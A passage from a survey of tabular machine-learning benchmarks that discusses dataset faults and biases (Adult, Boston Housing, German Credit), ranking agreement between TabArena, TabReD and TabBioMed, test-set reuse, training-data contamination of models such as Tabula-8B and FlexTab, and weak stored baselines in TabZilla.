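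TabArena and TabBioMed both still include the dataset. It has faults that are easy to miss, such as the many rows that give a blood pressure, body mass index or insulin level of zero, which is impossible for a living person. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues treat these zeros as missing values, which leaves more than a tenth of the table blank. A method's score on the data is a poor guide to how well it would predict diabetes elsewhere, because the disease was unusually common in this community.

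**Adult** is the most popular tabular dataset in fairness research. It has 48,842 rows from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that this threshold was at about the 76th percentile of all incomes, but the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be quite accurate for women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. The paper also shows that changing the threshold greatly changes the measured gaps between groups and the accuracy that a method loses by reducing them.

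Ding and colleagues built a replacement for Adult from newer census surveys, with tasks on income, employment, health insurance, housing and travel to work. It covers every US state and several years, so researchers can check whether a method that is fair in one state is also fair in another. It is a much better source than Adult, but it still covers only the United States.

Boston Housing raises a different problem. It describes 506 districts around Boston in 1970, and the task is to predict the typical house price. One of its features is

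B = 1000 × (b − 0.63)²,

where b is the share of residents who are Black. The formula builds in an assumption that prices fall as this share rises to 63% and then recover. It also hides the original numbers, because a district where the share is 50% and one where it is 76% both get a B of 16.9. The Python library scikit-learn, which had supplied the dataset to countless beginners, removed it in 2022, and Erickson and colleagues excluded it from TabArena on ethical grounds.

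German Credit can't be used to compare women with men, because it gives single men the same code as women who are not single. Data preparation can also exclude people, even from better datasets. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 experiments in 142 publications and found that researchers commonly removed minority groups while preparing the data, and that some protected characteristics hardly appeared at all. A study that merges or drops small ethnic groups can't show whether a method is fair to them.

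Similar mismatches occur with images. Longjohn and colleagues describe a US government dataset for testing face recognition that includes photographs from an archive of Mexican visa applications. Researchers have used it as a general test of face recognition, although nobody chose those photographs to represent people in general.

There is little evidence on which countries and languages the datasets cover. The published descriptions of TabArena and TabBioMed classify datasets by size, source, type of problem and other properties, but not by country. The datasets' names and sources show that coverage depends heavily on individual donors. I-Cheng Yeh, a researcher in Taiwan, donated three of TabArena's 51 datasets to UCI, on concrete, blood donors and credit-card defaults. A fourth covers bankruptcies of Taiwanese companies, so Taiwan is better represented than many far larger countries. For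 BeyondArena, Purucker and colleagues also searched Zindi, a competition site that focuses on African problems, which should improve geographic coverage a little.

### Industrial data

The best way to test whether these gaps matter is to compare method rankings on a general suite and a specialised one. Rubachev and colleagues tested 18 methods on TabReD's eight industrial datasets and also compared several of them on an older academic benchmark.

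Averaging several networks and representing numbers in a richer way each improved a plain neural network on both the academic benchmark and TabReD. Looking up similar training rows before predicting, as TabR and the related model ModernNCA do, helped only on the academic benchmark, as did training for longer on artificially altered copies of the rows. On TabReD, an average of several networks with the richer number representation had the best average rank, 2.4, compared with 2.9 for XGBoost, 5.0 for the plain network, 5.6 for ModernNCA and 6.0 for TabR.

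A researcher who saw only the academic results would have chosen the wrong techniques for this kind of data. But the comparison doesn't show why those techniques failed. Rubachev and colleagues suspect changes over time and the many overlapping or irrelevant columns, and TabReD's datasets have both. The choice of validation rows also put models that look up similar rows at a disadvantage (see the section on leakage).

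TabReD is itself biased towards large, carefully engineered industrial tables that change over time, as its creators acknowledge. It contains nothing from medicine, science or the social sciences. Four of its eight datasets come from the same technology company and concern cooking times, deliveries, driving times and the weather. With so few datasets, a method that suits this company's way of building features could rise several places in the ranking.

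### Biomedical data

TabBioMed gives a more reassuring result. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues compared its ranking with TabArena's for the 13 models that both had tested.

| Model | Type | Place on TabArena | Place on TabBioMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 1 | 1 |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | Foundation model | 2 | 2 |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 3 | 5 |
| TabDPT | Foundation model | 4 | 4 |
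| TabM | Neural network | 5 | 3 |
| LightGBM | Trees | 6 | 9 |
| CatBoost | Trees | 7 | 7 |
| iLTM | Foundation model | 8 | 6 |
| XGBoost | Trees | 9 | 10 |
| xRFM | Trees | 10 | 8 |
| Random forest | Trees | 11 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbours | Simple baseline | 12 | 13 |
| Linear model | Simple baseline | 13 | 12 |

The same five models lead both lists, and the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, where 1 means identical order) is 0.92. Only 9 of the 78 pairs of models change order. The last three models are far behind on both suites, which makes agreement more likely. Among the other ten, 8 of 45 pairs change order. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since TabBioMed's ten best models do not differ significantly.

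Agreement is weaker within each type of task. The correlation is 0.65 for classification with two classes, 0.61 with more classes and 0.56 for regression, and in each case the two benchmarks share only three of their top five models. These rankings are noisier because they use fewer datasets, especially for regression, where TabBioMed has only 12. TabArena's order is therefore a less reliable guide for biomedical regression problems than the overall figure suggests.

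Linear models also do better relative to the random forest on TabBioMed than on TabArena, but the comparison doesn't show this because TabBioMed's entry called "linear model" is untuned. Three tuned versions that limit the size of the coefficients, which helps when there are many columns, have average ranks between 10.9 and 11.4, slightly better than the random forest's 11.6. On TabArena, a linear model tuned in this way comes last of the 13, well behind the random forest. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues find that as the ratio of features to rows rises, simple models become more competitive and foundation models' lead over them narrows. A general suite without such wide tables would give a doctor with 100 patients and 10,000 measurements too little reason to try a simple method first.

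TabBioMed's 94 tasks come from only 42 sources, which limits their variety. Twelve tasks use genetic data from the same collection of people, and eleven come from a single collection of molecular datasets. Grouping tasks that share people, cells or molecules leaves 71 separate units. When Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues weighted every source equally, TabICLv2 took first place in the Elo ranking from RealTabPFN-2.5, and iLTM replaced TabDPT in the top five. Four of the benchmark's authors also helped develop iLTM, which they disclose.

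The suite's creators also warn that public data may not represent rare diseases, underrepresented populations or the procedures of a particular hospital. All the models receive the same prepared table, so the results can't show whether a specialist method working directly on, say, protein sequences would do better.

### Matching a suite to one's own data

Readers could correct for poor coverage if they knew which properties of a dataset favour which models. Herre and colleagues looked for such properties in the TabArena results, using hundreds of measures of size, redundancy and the distribution of values. No measure was reliably linked to whether neural networks or tree-based models did better. A model given all the measures predicted the winning family for 47% of unseen datasets, while always choosing the family that won more often was right for 55%.

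One useful rule for choosing between two foundation models is that TabICLv2 tends to do better than TabPFN-2.6 when a table's columns largely repeat one another, and worse when the columns are independent. The rule was right on 39 of the 51 datasets, compared with 26 for the simple guess. That result is somewhat optimistic, because the rule was derived from the same 51 datasets.

In an experiment with artificial data, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6 both had a ROC AUC of about 0.86 when given three informative columns. Adding 765 columns of independent noise lowered TabICLv2's score to 0.73 but TabPFN-2.6's only to 0.85. When the added columns were near-copies of one another instead, TabICLv2 scored 0.83 and TabPFN-2.6 scored 0.84. Most of TabArena's datasets have too few columns to reveal this weakness in TabICLv2.

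Herre and colleagues can't tell whether there are no other rules or whether 51 datasets are too few to find them. OmniTabBench has sixty times as many datasets, but it skips much of the checking and all of the tuning to include them. It also excludes datasets whose descriptions don't make the target clear, so it favours well-described data. For now, someone with an unusual table will probably learn more from a few carefully chosen datasets of the same kind than from a high rank on a general leaderboard.

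## Repeated use of public test data and its presence in training data

The popular datasets have been public for years, some for decades, and this can inflate scores in two ways. Researchers who try many methods on the same test rows tend to keep the ones that happen to suit those rows. The datasets can also end up in a model's pretraining data.

### How repeated testing overfits

A researcher could get a perfect score on the bank's four test borrowers without any model if a website accepted predictions for borrowers 7 to 10 and returned only the accuracy. Predicting "yes" for everyone scores 50%. Changing borrower 7 to "no" raises the score to 75%, so she did not repay. Also changing borrower 8 to "no" lowers it again, so that borrower did repay, and the same test shows that borrower 9 repaid too. Those two account for both correct answers in the first submission, so borrower 10 did not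 repay. The fifth submission is right for all four, but it can't predict whether any other applicant would repay a loan.

Larger test sets make this much harder. Suppose 1,000 researchers each guess at random for 1,000 test rows, half of them in each class. Everyone's true accuracy is 50%, but the luckiest will score about 55%. With 50,000 test rows, the luckiest would score only about 50.7%. In general, if t methods have the same true accuracy and nobody used the test scores to design them, the best score exceeds that accuracy on average by at most

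√(ln t / 2N),

where N is the number of test rows. This limit grows slowly with the number of methods. Going from a thousand methods to a million raises it by only about 40%.

The limit no longer holds once researchers use earlier scores to design later methods. Suppose a researcher takes the same 1,000 sets of random guesses on 1,000 rows, reverses every guess in the sets that scored below 50%, and predicts each row by majority vote. Each set is now right slightly more often than wrong on these rows, and the vote combines the slight advantages. It scores about 79% on the test rows but still only 50% on new ones. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) therefore stresses that how people use a test set matters as well as how often they use it.

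*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents an algorithm that can check many guesses against one test set, even when each guess depends on earlier results, and provably avoid overfitting. Few benchmarks use this or a similar method, and most simply report the score.

### What researchers found on ImageNet, CIFAR and Kaggle

In Kaggle competitions, contestants see scores on one set of hidden rows while they work, and the organisers use other rows for the final result. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reported that comparing the two scores frequently revealed significant overfitting.

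Two studies from 2019 found less overfitting to reused test data than many had feared. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. However, the models ranked in nearly the same order, and a gain in accuracy on the old images usually came with a larger gain on the new ones. If years of choosing models by their scores on the old images had caused the drop, the leading models should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

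The other study, by Roelofs and colleagues, covered about a hundred Kaggle competitions. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), it used fresh test data from the organisers and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives the same account of the classification competitions. This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the report from 2014, because contestants probably talk more about the few competitions in which the final ranking shocked them.

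One explanation is that many benchmarks have many classes. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is almost always wrong, so a change in the score reveals little about the right answers. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives another explanation, which is that the models being tested are similar to one another. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of 1,000 rows. If their errors are unrelated, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points from chance alone. If one is right and the other wrong on only 5% of the rows, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points. Trying many similar models therefore gives fewer chances of a lucky score than the number of attempts suggests.

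A related problem can occur within a single experiment, when a search over a model's settings fits the validation data too closely and ends with settings that do worse on new data than others it had already tried. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed results from several large studies and found at least some of this effect in about 40% of tuning runs.

It is less clear how far the reassuring results from 2019 apply to tabular data. Bischl and colleagues knew of no documented case of such overfitting in 2025, but hardly anyone could have documented one for the older datasets. New photographs are easy to collect, whereas nobody can collect another thousand of the German bank's loans from 1973. The test sets are also far smaller than ImageNet's. If a third of the German Credit rows are used for testing, the measured accuracy of a method with a true accuracy of 75% has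 a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. The best of 100 equally good methods with unrelated errors would then appear about six points more accurate than it is. Real methods make similar errors, so the actual overestimate is probably much smaller. Averaging over dozens of datasets also removes much of the chance variation, unless designers have been tuning their methods on those same datasets.

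### Three kinds of contamination

Contamination is a more direct problem, because it can give a model the answers. Its most obvious form is verbatim memorization, where a model given the first rows of a file can write out the next ones. Row overlap is a broader category that includes any case where the test rows and their labels were in the training data, whether or not the model can reproduce them. In task leakage, the training data doesn't include the test rows, but it has other tables that contain the answer. If a bank wanted to predict a borrower's region from a postcode, a model could use any address list in its training data.

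*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the precautions that fail to stop it. Keeping the test rows private prevents only direct contamination. For example, a private genetics benchmark written from published case reports is contaminated from the start if those reports are in the training data. The paper also counts answers that a model finds during the test as contamination. An AI agent with web access that has to predict loan defaults on German Credit could download the labels from UCI.

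### Language models that can recite datasets

Language models are especially likely to have been trained on public test data, since much of their training text comes from the web, where there are many copies of popular datasets. In 2024 Bordt and colleagues designed four tests of verbatim memorization. A model has to continue a file from its first rows, produce the next row from the rows before it, produce only the beginning of the next row, or fill in one missing value. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized many popular datasets, including all of Iris and the UCI Wine data. When they altered datasets so that a model could no longer rely on memory, accuracy fell by six percentage points.

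These tests can miss contamination in weaker models. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, ran them on six other language models. The largest Qwen model completed 182 of 250 rows of Iris correctly, while a Llama model completed only 5. None of the six completed a single row of Adult, the census data popular in fairness research, although copies of it are widespread on the web.

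Silvestri and colleagues then tried multiple-choice questions with five options. In one kind, the model is given a row with a fifth of its values hidden and picks the right values. In the other, it picks the real row from five. They asked the same questions about altered versions of each dataset, including one with anonymous column names and codes and one with each column sampled independently, so that its rows no longer described real cases. They found evidence of contamination in four of eight popular datasets.

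Silvestri and colleagues' basic criterion provides limited evidence that a model trained on a dataset, because it only requires the model to beat random guessing on the real data. A model that never trained on the dataset might do so because it has learned from other text that, for example, teenagers are rarely widowed. Even picking the most common values can beat random guessing, since the wrong options are drawn from all the values in a column. The researchers include a baseline that uses these frequencies and treat beating it as stronger evidence, but general knowledge could still explain that result.

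### Tabula-8B

In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) examined how much of Tabula-8B's apparent ability could come from contamination. Gardner and colleagues had built the model in 2024 by training a Llama 3 language model on T4, a collection of about four million tables from the web and GitHub. They reported that, with only a few labelled examples per dataset, it was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost and TabPFN. They acknowledged that up to a third of their test tables might occur in T4, but expected this to have little effect. They also published T4, without which others could not have checked this.

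Gorla and Puduppully compared Tabula-8B with a rule that always predicts the most common class, using 165 Kaggle datasets from the model's original evaluation. Tabula-8B averaged 63.4% accuracy and the rule 48.7%, but the model did no better than the rule on 65 of the datasets. On a dataset about strokes, both scored 94.9%. The model's median gain over the rule was 2.5 percentage points on tasks with two classes and slightly negative on tasks with more. Most of the average gain came from tasks that involved predicting which quarter of the range of values a number falls in, where the median gain was 32.6 points.

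They then searched T4 for rows from the ten datasets on which the model did best, and found some form of contamination in eight.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Accuracy | What they found in T4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US women's employment | Whether a woman is in the labour force | 99.6% | All 753 rows, with labels |
| Five sets of share and Bitcoin prices | Closing price, in four bands | 98.8–99.1% | Rows that include the closing price, some in several files |
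| Pokémon | A character's type | 99.0% | All 98 rows they looked for, with labels |
| Peloton workouts | Day of the week | 99.4% | No Peloton rows, but the same dates and weekdays in other tables |

An exact comparison of files would have missed the employment data, because some column names differ between the copies. No search for duplicate rows would flag the Peloton dataset, where the task is to predict the weekday of a workout from features that include its date. But T4 has 844 records from unrelated tables that contain both 30 November 2021 and "Tuesday", so a model trained on T4 could have learned the weekday from them. The weekday can also be calculated from the date, so the task was already a poor test of learning from tables.

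A second fault in the price datasets is that their features include an "adjusted" closing price, which is usually almost identical to the closing price the model must predict. A model could therefore score nearly 100% on rows that were never in its training data, so contamination may have added little to the scores.

To see what training on tables had contributed to Tabula-8B, Gorla and Puduppully trained the same Llama model on 50,000 general instructions with answers, none involving tables. On the 119 datasets with ordinary classes, the Llama model averaged 47.7% without further training and 58.6% after instruction training, while Tabula-8B averaged 63.5%. So about two thirds of Tabula-8B's improvement could come from learning to follow instructions. Without five contaminated datasets, the share rises to 73%.

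For the tasks with four bands, they also gave the instruction-trained model 10,000 examples of that format from 20 datasets and tested it on the other 26. On the 12 financial datasets, Tabula-8B beat the most-common-class rule by 66.1 points and the instruction-trained model beat it by 48.2. On the 14 non-financial datasets, the gains were 6.5 and 6.7 points, so Tabula-8B no longer had an advantage there on this format.

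The remaining lead is about five points on ordinary classification, and part of it comes from contaminated datasets. The comparison is imperfect because the 10,000 extra examples came from tables, so that model had some training on them, and because Llama's original training text may also have contained some of the test data. Gorla and Puduppully looked for contamination only in the datasets with the best scores, which shows that it exists but not how common it is. Still, a model that had learned to predict from tables in general should have kept more of its lead on the 14 non-financial datasets.

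It is hard to rule out memorization by testing a finished model. In *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings*, Schindler, Schambach and Höhne (2026) use a language model, which they also trained on T4, to add features to text-heavy tables. On a suite of such tables, this raised TabICLv2's accuracy from 78.3% to 80.8%. When they used a fixed code to replace every letter with another, accuracy fell back to 78.2%, and they concluded that the gain came from the meaning of the words. But scrambling the text would also stop a language model from matching a table to a memorized copy, so the result fits both explanations. Their better argument is that their language model predicts more accurately the more example rows it gets, since memorized labels should help even without examples.

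### Synthetic and real pretraining

Most tabular foundation models avoid overlap between training and test rows by training only on synthetic tables. A program generates random rules that connect columns and uses them to produce tables, and the network learns to predict one column from the others. TabPFN and most of its successors are trained this way, as are TabICL and TabICLv2.

Other developers prefer to train on real tables, which may contain patterns that synthetic tables lack. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained this way. TabDPT was trained to predict hidden columns in 123 OpenML tables. Real-TabPFN started from TabPFNv2, which was trained on synthetic tables, and was trained further on 71 tables from OpenML and Kaggle.

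TabDPT's developers removed training datasets that overlapped with OpenML-CC18 and CTR23, the suites they planned to use for testing, and Real-TabPFN's developers did the same for the AutoML Benchmark. The training data can still overlap with other benchmarks. For example, TabDPT's training data exclude German Credit because it belongs to CC18, but they include a reduced form of the Taiwanese credit-card dataset, which is also part of TabArena.

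*TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the developers of the newer Real-TabPFN-2.5 also removed overlaps with TabArena. Yet their training list includes "artificial-characters", the TabZilla dataset of capital letters described in the section on leakage, so the model's score on TabZilla would include a dataset it was trained on. The list also has "BNG(breast-w)", which consists of artificial rows generated by a statistical model fitted to a well-known UCI cancer dataset. These rows were made to imitate the real ones, but a search for identical rows would not connect the two datasets.

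### Three overlap checks from 2026

The most thorough search for test data in training data concerns FlexTab, a foundation model from the software company SAP that trained on about 300,000 real tables. In *FlexTab*, Polewczyk, Schambach and colleagues (2026) compared these with their 158 test tables. They first hashed each row, ignoring column order, and flagged a test table if at least 10% of its rows also occurred in a single training table. This found 8 tables, but exact hashes miss altered copies.

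They then used a network that estimates how much two tables overlap. It matched almost every test table to a training table that supposedly shared more than half its content. Most of these matches were false, because two large tables of numbers have many values in common, such as 0, 1 and 2, even if one describes borrowers and the other describes trees. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, examined the three closest matches for each test table, and the researchers checked the ones it accepted by hand. They confirmed overlaps for 25 test tables, including the original 8. Fifteen of the 25 are in TabArena.

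An exact search alone would therefore have missed two thirds of the known overlaps, and the network alone would have flagged nearly the whole benchmark as overlapping. The count of 25 is probably too low, since the second search used samples of at most 10,000 rows from each training table and nobody examined matches beyond the closest three. However, nine of the 48 confirmed pairs lack the column to be predicted in the test, so those copies could not have revealed the labels.

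Baesens and colleagues compared their 21 credit datasets with the published training lists of TabDPT and Real-TabPFN by name, source, target and size. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues made a similar comparison for the 94 tasks in TabBioMed, the biomedical suite, and counted a task as overlapping if its data came from the same source as a model's training data. This definition is broad enough to include different versions of the same data. TabDPT trained on a seven-feature version of the US hospital diabetes data, while the TabBioMed task has 40 features.

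| Check | Test tables | With overlap | Scores and rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polewczyk and colleagues | 158 | 25 | FlexTab's median gap to TabPFN-2.6 is −0.3 points on tables with overlap and −0.2 on the others |
| Baesens and colleagues | 21 | 3 | TabDPT's average rank is 13.0 on two datasets with overlap and 12.5 on the other 12 default datasets |
| Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues | 94 | 15 | Four of the five leading models stay in the top five without the 15 tasks |

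(The FlexTab comparison covers only TabArena and a small version of TALENT, which have 21 of the 25 tables.)

None of the checks found a clear benefit from overlap. Polewczyk and colleagues think this is because FlexTab trains on each table only a few times, with random rows and a random target, and is too small to memorize much. The random target is a good reason to expect less harm from overlap, but "a few times" may be an understatement. If each of the roughly 30 million training steps uses one table, the average table is used about 100 times.

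### Why a stable ranking proves little

TabBioMed shows how hard such results are to interpret. Eleven of the 15 tasks overlap with the training data of one model, iLTM. If contamination had helped iLTM, one might expect its rank to fall without those tasks, but it rose from seventh to sixth. Only one of the 15 tasks overlaps with TabDPT's training data, yet TabDPT rose from fifth to joint first by average rank. Most of that rise must come from the changed mix of datasets.

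The same effect could hide a benefit to iLTM. Suppose a model has an average rank of 8.6 on 83 clean tasks, and contamination improves its average rank on 11 others from 10 to 9. Its overall average is 8.65. Removing the 11 tasks improves that to 8.6, so the model seems to have gained nothing from contamination, even though it gained a full place on those tasks.

Comparing tables that overlap with training data to tables that don't has a similar problem, because the two groups differ in other ways. Tables in training collections are often old and popular, which may make them easier or harder for a particular model. Polewczyk and colleagues partly correct for this by comparing FlexTab with TabPFN-2.6, which was trained on synthetic data. They found no significant difference between the two groups with two statistical tests, but they did with a third that is more sensitive to extreme values.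 Contamination may therefore affect results on a few tables without changing the median.

Even a modest benefit from contamination could change which model ranks first. Suppose it raised a model's share of wins by ten percentage points on 15 of TabArena's 51 datasets. The model's overall share would rise by about three percentage points, adding 20 or more Elo points, which is more than the 17 that separated the top two models in TabArena's first round.

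The most informative test would be to train the same model with and without the dataset in question. Baesens and colleagues come close by comparing TabPFNv2 with Real-TabPFN, which started from TabPFNv2 and whose training data include a set of vehicle loans. On that dataset, Real-TabPFN has a ROC AUC of 0.6277, compared with 0.6279 for TabPFNv2. On the 13 other default datasets, the difference ranges from −0.0017 to +0.0013, so there is no sign that training on the vehicle loans helped. This is good evidence, but only about one dataset and one model. We can infer little from it about language models, which have many more parameters and may have trained on dozens of copies of the same table.

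### Tuning on public suites

Public datasets can still influence the design of models pretrained on synthetic data. The program that generates the synthetic tables has many settings, such as how many columns to create and how complicated the rules should be, and the network has more. Developers train versions with different settings, and the obvious way to choose among them is to see which predicts best on real datasets. TabPFN's developers used two of the datasets in TALENT for this, as mentioned in the section on duplicates. Baesens and colleagues acknowledge that such indirect exposure remains possible for all the synthetically pretrained models in their study.

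Choosing between versions of a model by their scores on a whole benchmark suite is also overfitting by repeated testing. It reveals much less about the test data than training on test rows does. Choosing one of 1,000 versions gives at most as much information as about ten yes-or-no answers, whereas German Credit alone has 1,000 labels. But the information accumulates with every new version, and developers also learn from each other's published results. A list of the training data would not reveal this overfitting, and removing duplicate rows would not fix it.

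The best check is to test models on data that were never public. Seven of the 21 credit datasets are proprietary, so model developers presumably could not train or tune on them. TabPFN-3, the strongest foundation model in the study, predicted better than CatBoost on six of the seven. If the two were equally good, TabPFN-3 would win on at least six about 6% of the time, so the result could be due to chance. Still, it suggests that familiarity with public benchmarks is not the main reason for TabPFN-3's lead. It can't show whether that familiarity explains the small differences between foundation models, which mostly determine their order on a leaderboard.

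## Model zoos and stored results as baselines

Researchers who propose a new method often compare it with trained models, predictions or scores that others have published, because running every established method again takes a lot of computing. If these stored baselines are weak, every comparison that relies on them makes the new method look better than it is.

### What can be stored besides data

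A repository can store four kinds of results. The table uses the ten borrowers from the first section.

| Stored item | For the ten borrowers | What others can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75% accuracy on borrowers 7 to 10 | Compare it with their own score on the same task |
| Predictions | Each test borrower's predicted chance of repaying | Calculate other scores, combine models |
| Tuning history | Validation and test results for every setting tried | Try other ways of choosing settings |
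| Trained model | The rule itself, or a network's learned numbers (its weights) | Run it on new data or train it further |

Predictions are much more informative than scores. Suppose three models give the test borrowers these chances of repaying, and any chance above 50% counts as a "yes".

| Borrower | Repaid? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | no | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 8 | yes | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
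| 9 | yes | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 10 | no | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Each model is right for three of the four borrowers, so their scores are the same. Averaging the predictions of A and B gives 0.45, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.30, which is right for all four. The average of A and C is still wrong for borrower 9, because both models make the same mistake. Someone who had only the three scores could not know which pair to combine.

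### What the collections admit

Hugging Face lets any registered user publish a trained model, whatever its quality. Curated model zoos such as RobustBench are more selective. RobustBench collects image classifiers designed to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to a picture, and tests them with a standard set of attacks. It excludes some designs, such as those that make random choices while predicting, because the standard attacks can't reliably measure their robustness. The library timm offers a large range of image models with published scores on ImageNet. With these zoos, a researcher who has a new set of test images can try dozens of models without training any.

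Trained models are less useful for tabular data, because a model fitted to one bank's columns can't run on another bank's table. Tabular foundation models are the main exception. For most other methods, researchers reuse predictions and scores instead.

OpenML's server scores the uploaded predictions but can't check the training, which happens on the uploader's own computer. Bischl and colleagues warn that some models may have been trained on test rows, or with a random starting point that the uploader picked because it scored well. Few researchers contribute runs. Of the 27 papers in Bischl and colleagues' review that uploaded experimental results, 20 had a co-author from the OpenML core team.

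The maintainers of TabRepo and TabArena run the experiments themselves. TabRepo, which Salinas and Erickson published in 2024, covers 200 datasets with up to 200 settings per model. For TabArena, Erickson and colleagues put every model into the same tested software and agreed on the range of settings with the model's developers where they could. They allow one hour for each setting on each train-test split. They save the settings, training times, hardware, scores, and predictions on validation and test rows.

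Erickson and colleagues compared 13 earlier benchmarks. Only two of them, including TabRepo, published predictions as well as scores. Seven published only scores, and four published no reusable results.

### Testing ensembles and tuning methods without retraining

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. One common procedure starts with the model that does best on the validation rows, then repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the combined validation score. It can add the same model more than once, which gives that model more weight. None of these steps requires training if the predictions already exist.

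In TabArena, testing one tunable model on one small dataset takes 48,240 training runs (201 settings × 8 validation folds × 30 test splits), and repeating the whole first round would take about 15 years if the experiments ran one after another. A researcher with a new way of combining the settings can test it on TabArena's stored predictions without any training runs. Bischl and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Purucker and colleagues compared ensembles using predictions stored on OpenML, with a fraction of the usual computation.

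Stored tuning histories save computation in a similar way. To see how a model would have done if only 25 settings had been tried instead of 200, a researcher can draw 25 at random from the record, pick the one with the best validation score and look up its test score. Repeating this a thousand times takes almost no computation and shows how much the result depends on which settings are drawn.

Looking up stored results works only for settings that someone has already run. Many tuning methods propose new settings during the search, so some benchmarks use a surrogate, a model that predicts how well an untried setting would score. YAHPO Gym, for example, draws on more than four million stored results for seven algorithms on up to 119 OpenML datasets. However, the surrogate's errors then affect which tuning method appears best.

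Stored test predictions also make it easy to tune on the test rows by accident, for example by choosing ensemble members by their test scores instead of their validation scores. Taking the best of hundreds of OpenML runs as a baseline causes a similar problem, because the top score is partly luck, which makes the baseline too hard to beat. In the best-documented failure, which concerns TabZilla, the baseline was too easy to beat.

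### TabZilla's weak baselines

McElfresh and colleagues published full tuning results for TabZilla, which made it a convenient source of baselines. They had tested at most 30 settings per model, with a limit of ten hours, and chosen among them by holdout validation. Suppose only 5% of a model's possible settings are really good. The chance that n random trials include at least one of them is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

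which is 40% for ten trials, 79% for 30 and over 99% for 100. A model that runs out of time after ten trials may therefore never get a good setting.

In their 2025 critique, Tschalzev and colleagues reran XGBoost and a plain neural network (MLP) on TabZilla's 36 hardest datasets with the same train-test splits. They ran 100 tuning trials for nearly all datasets, the first 20 random and the rest guided by earlier results. They chose the final setting by either holdout validation or five-fold cross-validation, then ranked their results with the original ones. The table shows their four entries and the main original ones.

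| Model | Tuning | Average rank | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | New, cross-validation | 1.77 | 0.34 |
| MLP | New, cross-validation | 2.10 | 0.34 |
| XGBoost | New, holdout | 4.13 | 0.36 |
| XGBoost | Original | 5.56 | 0.39 |
| CatBoost | Original | 5.84 | 0.45 |
| MLP | New, holdout | 6.09 | 0.40 |
| LightGBM | Original | 6.85 | 0.45 |
| MLP | Original | 10.79 | 0.96 |

The MLP improved from 10.79 to 2.10 and overtook all 18 of TabZilla's original entries. XGBoost improved less because its original results were already much better. It ended up slightly ahead of the MLP on rank, with no difference in average log loss.

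More than half of the MLP's improvement appeared before the validation method changed, since its rank with holdout was already 6.09. The larger number of trials probably explains much of this. Tschalzev and colleagues report that they did not change the models, but they chose their own range of settings and scaled the data in their own way, which may also have helped.

This experiment shows that beating every result in TabZilla required no new method. It doesn't show that a plain MLP is better than CatBoost or LightGBM, because those models kept their original tuning and would probably also have improved with 100 trials and cross-validation.

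### Why holdout validation understated the models

With holdout validation, the choice of setting depends on a small number of rows. Suppose a researcher reserves 100 of 500 training rows for validation. If a setting's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points by chance. Five-fold cross-validation tests the setting on all 500 rows, which reduces the standard deviation to about 1.8 points. When 100 settings are compared on only 100 rows, the top one often scores highest by chance.

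A short calculation shows the cost. Suppose the true quality of the settings is normally distributed with a standard deviation of τ, and validation adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ. The setting that looks best out of 100 is then better than the average setting by about

2.5 × τ² / √(τ² + σ²).

With no noise, the gain is 2.5τ. If the holdout noise is as large as the true variation (σ = τ), the gain falls to 1.8τ. Using five times as many validation rows divides the noise variance by five and raises the gain to 2.3τ, if the errors in the five parts are uncorrelated.

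Holdout can also waste data. For many models, the validation rows determine when training stops, so those rows can't also be used to fit the model. With five-fold cross-validation, each row helps to train four of the five models.

Tschalzev and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the five cross-validation models, whereas holdout produced only one model. Averaging cancels some of the random differences between models, especially for neural networks. Their comparison therefore combines the effects of better-chosen settings, more data and averaging.

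Their results for individual datasets suggest that averaging mattered. On the 17 smallest datasets for which they ran both methods, the median reduction in log loss was 0.057 for the MLP, 0.039 for LightGBM, 0.027 for XGBoost and 0.014 for TabM. TabM may have gained the least because it already averages many slightly different predictors. It may also have had less to gain, because its results depend less on the settings.

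The choice of validation method could change which model came first. On a small heart-disease dataset, XGBoost had a lower log loss than the MLP with holdout (0.449 versus 0.523), but the MLP had the lower loss with cross-validation (0.376 versus 0.416). On German Credit, the validation method mattered more than the choice of model. Switching to cross-validation improved the four models' log loss by 0.014 to 0.034, after which the best and worst differed by only 0.010.

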